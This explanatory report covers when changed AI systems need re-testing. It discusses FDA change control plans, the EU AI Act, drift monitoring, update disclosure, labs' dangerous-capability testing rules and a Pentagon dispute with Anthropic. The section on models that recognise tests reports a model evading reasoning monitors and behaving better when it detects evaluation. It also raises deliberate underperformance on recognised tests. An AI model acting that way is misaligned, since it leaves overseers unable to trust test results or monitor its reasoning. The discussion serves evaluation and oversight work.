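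The evidence for skipping re-tests after a change of model is weaker, and it covers only a move to a larger model from the same provider in the same harness. Even then, whether to skip a re-test depends on how clear the earlier result was. The largest shift in any skill's effect after a change of model was 11.5 points, so a skill that had added 15 points would probably still be worth keeping, but one that had added a single point needs a better test anyway. Cheng and colleagues' results are a reason to re-test after a change of provider or harness. In their study, the same skills added 11.9 points to GPT-5.5's pass rate in one harness and 19.5 in another.

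Frequent small re-tests can also lead an owner to restore a harmful skill by chance. Suppose a skill lowers accuracy by 5 points and changes the outcome on 15 percent of tasks. A re-test on 96 tasks would wrongly pass it about one time in eight. An owner who re-tests after every update and acts only on the latest result will eventually bring the skill back. It would be safer to combine each new result with the earlier ones while the tasks stay the same, and to overturn a clear verdict only on strong evidence. Under the formula for spacing checks, an update that rarely causes harm justifies only infrequent tests, and the money saved could pay for more tasks in each test.

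## Rules on when a changed system must be assessed again

The owner of an agent's skills can decide when to re-test them, but the maker of a medical device has less choice. A regulator assessed the device before it went on sale, and a later change can make that assessment outdated, so American and European rules specify which changes require a new one. AI laboratories have written their own rules for repeating tests of dangerous capabilities.

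### The FDA's change control plans

A maker that wants to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to send the FDA a new marketing submission, an application to sell the changed device. For smaller changes, it mainly has to keep records. Making a new submission for each significant change is slow for AI, since a maker may want to retrain a model often. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

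Plans are optional, and the guidance on writing them isn't binding. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed in advance
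- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

The last item matters because changes that look harmless separately can do damage in combination, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025.

In January 2025, when an earlier version of the guidance was in force, the FDA presented slides with examples of suitable changes. A maker might retrain a model on new data from the same kind of patient, make it work with another brand of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. But the device has to keep its intended use, and the plan should list only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

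One example in the slides is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. When retraining makes the model 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, the maker can release it without asking the FDA. But the maker needs a new submission to use the system with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't mention that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current guidance also has a flowchart and example scenarios.

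Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. A company can seek clearance for a device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the company must compare its own device with the version from before any planned changes. This prevents a series of permitted updates from becoming a baseline that the FDA never assessed.

The FDA recommends that makers update a device's labelling when a change affects how people use it. The labelling should describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will be told of changes. Makers could tell users through new instructions or a version history, for example, though a version history informs only those who read it. The FDA can make some labelling compulsory.

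### A lung-scan model updated under its plan

Fibresolve is an AI system made by Imvaria that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

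Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, which were to detect more than 30 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80 percent of those without it. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, meaning the results had to rule out, with reasonable confidence, a drop of 10 percentage points on either measure.

Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of these cases and version 2 detected 37. Among the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. The improvement could easily be due to chance, but version 2 clearly met the plan's conditions.

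Those conditions were fairly lenient. Judging by the published margins of error, a version that detected 5 percentage points fewer cases than version 1 would probably also have passed. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria, the system's maker, although the maker would normally run a test like this under any plan.

A more important limitation is that the patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients is a good way to isolate the effect of the update, but it can't show whether either version still works on this year's patients and scanners. A device could therefore pass every test in its plan while its track record becomes outdated for reasons unrelated to the update.

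Version 2 also needs the breathing measurement. For the 29 patients without one, the software used version 1 instead. If a hospital began recording the measurement more often, the software would therefore use version 2 for more patients, even though no one had released an update.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Afterwards, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, continuously collecting and analysing evidence of how the system performs in use.

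A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, for example by extending it to a new group of patients. A change is also substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. An unexpected fall in accuracy after an update or a new screen that makes human oversight harder could meet this second condition. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

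This exception resembles an American change control plan, but providers have less guidance on how to use it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes. The term "substantial modification" also has no matching concept in the Medical Device Regulation, the older EU law that covers these products too, so a provider might have to judge the same update by two different standards.

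Most of this does not yet apply to medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to August 2028. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), it also lets the European Commission limit those requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

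Under current device law, an update may count as a "significant change" and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, say that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes, which is still exposed to drift. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change control plans to the device law as well. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but expect limited benefits, because a plan covers only changes that the maker can foresee. A plan can't easily cover a model that learns continuously from new patients or an agent that looks up answers in a database others keep editing.

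The substantial-modification rule would not have applied to the sepsis alarm in spring 2020, because nobody had modified the software or its purpose. Only post-market monitoring could have detected the problem. The rule also wouldn't apply when a user of an approved insulin system becomes pregnant, because the provider's intended purpose stays the same.

### When drift counts as a significant change

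*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medical device regulator. The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and likely impact. Abrupt drift happens within days or weeks, while gradual drift might take five or ten years.

The size of a drift has no universal unit, so it could be measured by the fall in accuracy or by the number of patients who would now get different treatment. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance, a lower one for a warning and a higher one for action. The thresholds should depend on the harm involved. Some extra false alarms are acceptable in a screening test, but a system that sorts emergency patients becomes unsafe if it misses many more cases. Unexpected improvements need investigating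 too.

In one of their examples, a software update to mammography machines tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. The company that maintained the machines might have considered the update routine, and the AI's maker might not have known about it. A rule that applies only to changes in the AI would not have covered the update.

The group also suggests that sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities, whereas slow, small drift may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next planned maintenance. By this standard, the University of Michigan was right to pause its sepsis alarm. But the review gives no numerical thresholds, so makers must choose their own, and a maker that doesn't want to interrupt sales has some reason to set them high.

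*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals sometimes monitor tools that have no such plan, and a plan doesn't guarantee good monitoring. Still, Dolin and colleagues describe the usual practice as manual and sporadic, with clinicians checking average performance.

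One proposal is to use a sequence of statistical tests. The first checks whether the patients, or the relationship between their data and the right answer, have changed. If so, the next checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and a further step is to look for the patients most affected. The proposal covers predictive models but not chatbots. The main obstacle is that hospitals often learn the right answer late or never.

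When few answers have been confirmed, the result can depend on whether a test requires proof that the system got worse or proof that it didn't. Suppose a hospital has 100 confirmed cases from before a change and 100 from after it, and will tolerate a 5-point drop in accuracy. Accuracy falls from 90 percent to 80. Dolin and colleagues propose a test that presumes the system is sound until the data show a drop of more than 5 points. The system would pass, because the fall is only one standard error beyond the tolerance. Fibresolve's non-inferiority test presumes that the new version is worse. With 100 cases on each side, even a system that stayed at 90 percent would fail it, because the data couldn't rule out a 7-point drop.

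In routine monitoring, it is reasonable to presume that the system is sound, because constant false alarms would make the monitoring useless. But a hospital that monitors this way should not treat a pass as proof that the system still works. For a risky update, it makes more sense to require evidence that the new version is sound before accepting it, as Fibresolve's plan did.

US rules on monitoring are unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. On 1 October 2026 it listed finishing that guidance among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. It had received more than 500 comments by November,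 according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Permitted updates that users need to know about

An update can satisfy every rule and still change how people should read a system's answers. Hatherley named this problem "update opacity" in 2025. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, users may be unable to explain the new answers because nobody recorded the change, because they can't reach the record in time, or because the record is too technical for them to use.

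Announcing everything isn't a solution. A hospital with 20 AI systems, each updated monthly, would get 240 notices a year, and its staff would soon stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose that the provider announce an update only when it changes the system's behaviour by more than a set amount. It works as follows:

1. Before release, choose what to measure, such as accuracy, stability and performance for different groups of patients.
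2. Divide the possible results into levels. In a simple case, accuracy above 90 percent might be the top level.
3. After each update, measure again. If the system has dropped to a lower level, escalate, for example by withdrawing the update or seeking a new assessment.
4. If the level is unchanged, calculate how far the measurements have moved since the system was first deployed. If the distance is greater than a threshold, tell users.

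Their medical example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat stroke patients on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or keep them under observation. After eight months, new software on the hospital's scanners alters the images. The provider retrains the model on recent cases, and its overall accuracy improves slightly. The update is well within the permitted range. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often than before, so what doctors have learned about its behaviour is now partly wrong.

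Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it keeps an elderly patient under observation, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff, but neither can prove that the doctor knew about the change. Under the proposal, the doctor would have seen a banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 might differ from before, with a link to a short comparison, and auditors would get a fuller record.

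Some invented numbers show how much depends on what the provider measures. Suppose the update raises sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.91 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.86, and raises the share of patients over 75 with a transfer recommendation from 0.30 to 0.42. The simplest distance that Ferrario and Hatherley suggest adds up the changes, ignoring their signs:

0.01 + 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.14

With a threshold of 0.05, the provider has to tell users about the update. But if it measures only overall sensitivity and specificity, the distance is 0.02 and it doesn't have to tell them. The provider has to decide in advance to measure elderly patients separately, and an update may well affect a group that nobody thought to measure.

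The baseline is also a problem, because the rule compares each version with the one first deployed, whereas users adapt to the version they have now. If a later update returns all three figures to their original values, the distance is zero and the rule requires no notice, even though doctors have spent months getting used to the higher transfer rate. Conversely, while a system remains past the threshold, every update triggers a notice, however trivial.

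Comparing each update with the last version users were told about would fix both faults. It would also detect slow change, because small changes would add up until they crossed the threshold and prompted a notice.

Providers should also run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If they instead compared 50 elderly patients from before the update with 50 from after it, chance alone would move a 30 percent transfer rate by more than 5 points nearly 60 percent of the time, so users would often get notices when the system's behavior hadn't changed.

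Even a well-timed notice may not help. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, telling people that a model had been updated raised their trust above its original level. The stroke banner is better because it shows which recommendations may differ, but not whether the new ones are more accurate. Ferrario and Hatherley recognise that someone still needs to test which forms of disclosure improve people's reliance on a system. They also want users or their organisations to acknowledge each notice so that responsibility is clear. In an emergency room, a doctor could easily dismiss the banner to reach the scan and later take the blame.

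### Repeating tests for dangerous capabilities

AI laboratories test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Results from an early version of a model are weak evidence about a much stronger one, so the laboratories needed a rule for when to test again. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

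If effective compute grew a hundredfold, the fourfold rule would require three rounds of new tests and the sixfold rule two. Such rules are easy to check, and nobody has to guess in advance whether a model has become dangerous. But a fourfold increase triggers new tests whether the earlier model was harmless or just below the danger line. The time limits resemble the fixed schedules for checking equipment. They make up for the compute rule's failure to register gains from a better harness.

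Later versions rely more on judgement. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its time limit to six months, and in February 2026 it moved to publishing risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for an assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This avoids pointless tests of minor updates. However, someone at the company that wants to release the model usually has to decide what counts as material, and that decision requires some testing.

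The table compares what sets off a new assessment under each set of rules:

| Rules | What calls for a new assessment | What can change without one |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, for a device with a plan | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan | Whatever the plan describes, if it passes the agreed tests |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A new purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance | Planned changes, and others that don't affect compliance |
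| Anthropic, 2023 | Four times the effective compute, or three months | Smaller increases within three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Smaller increases within three months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A new frontier model, or a materially stronger version | Updates that the company considers minor |

### Models that recognise a test

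Repeating a test is informative only if the new model behaves in it as it would in real use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A new version of a model can look safer than the old one just because it recognises tests more often. Suppose both versions misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks, but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises one test in ten, it will misbehave in 9 percent of tests. If the new version recognises six in ten, it will misbehave in 4 percent. The company would see misbehaviour in tests fall by more than half, although the rate in real tasks had not changed.

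OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. Some of that improvement may be real, but some could come from the newer model being better at recognising simulations, and the scores alone don't show how much comes from each. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness, since a model might deliberately do badly on a test it recognises.

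Running the same test more often, or with more questions, doesn't solve this problem. A company could make its tests more realistic, or compare their results with a sample of real use, as far as privacy rules allow. It should at least report how often each version seemed to recognise the test, because a fall in misbehaviour is much weaker evidence of improvement if the new version also recognised the test more often.

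### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All these rules assume that the supplier can change its system, and they specify when someone should check the result. In 2026 the US government treated a supplier's power to change its system as a risk in itself. According to The Next Web, its dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

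The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army that relies on a model needs it to keep working the same way, and a supplier that objects to some uses might alter the model to prevent them. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to accept this argument and uphold the designation.

In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation, made under a different law, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, and in mid-November the ruling against it still stood. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings.

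The security concern is reasonable, since suppliers do change models without telling customers, sometimes by accident. But any company that hosts or updates its own model can do the same, including companies that accept every use the military wants, so the risk alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon should single out Anthropic. The government would presumably answer that an open disagreement about permitted uses makes interference more likely. The California court, however, saw the parallel designation as punishment for expressing that disagreement.

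A customer can reduce the risk without changing supplier if it can run a fixed copy of the model on its own machines and test each update before installing it. The supplier could then no longer suddenly change the model, but it also couldn't fix faults quickly, and the customer would have to do more of the checking itself.
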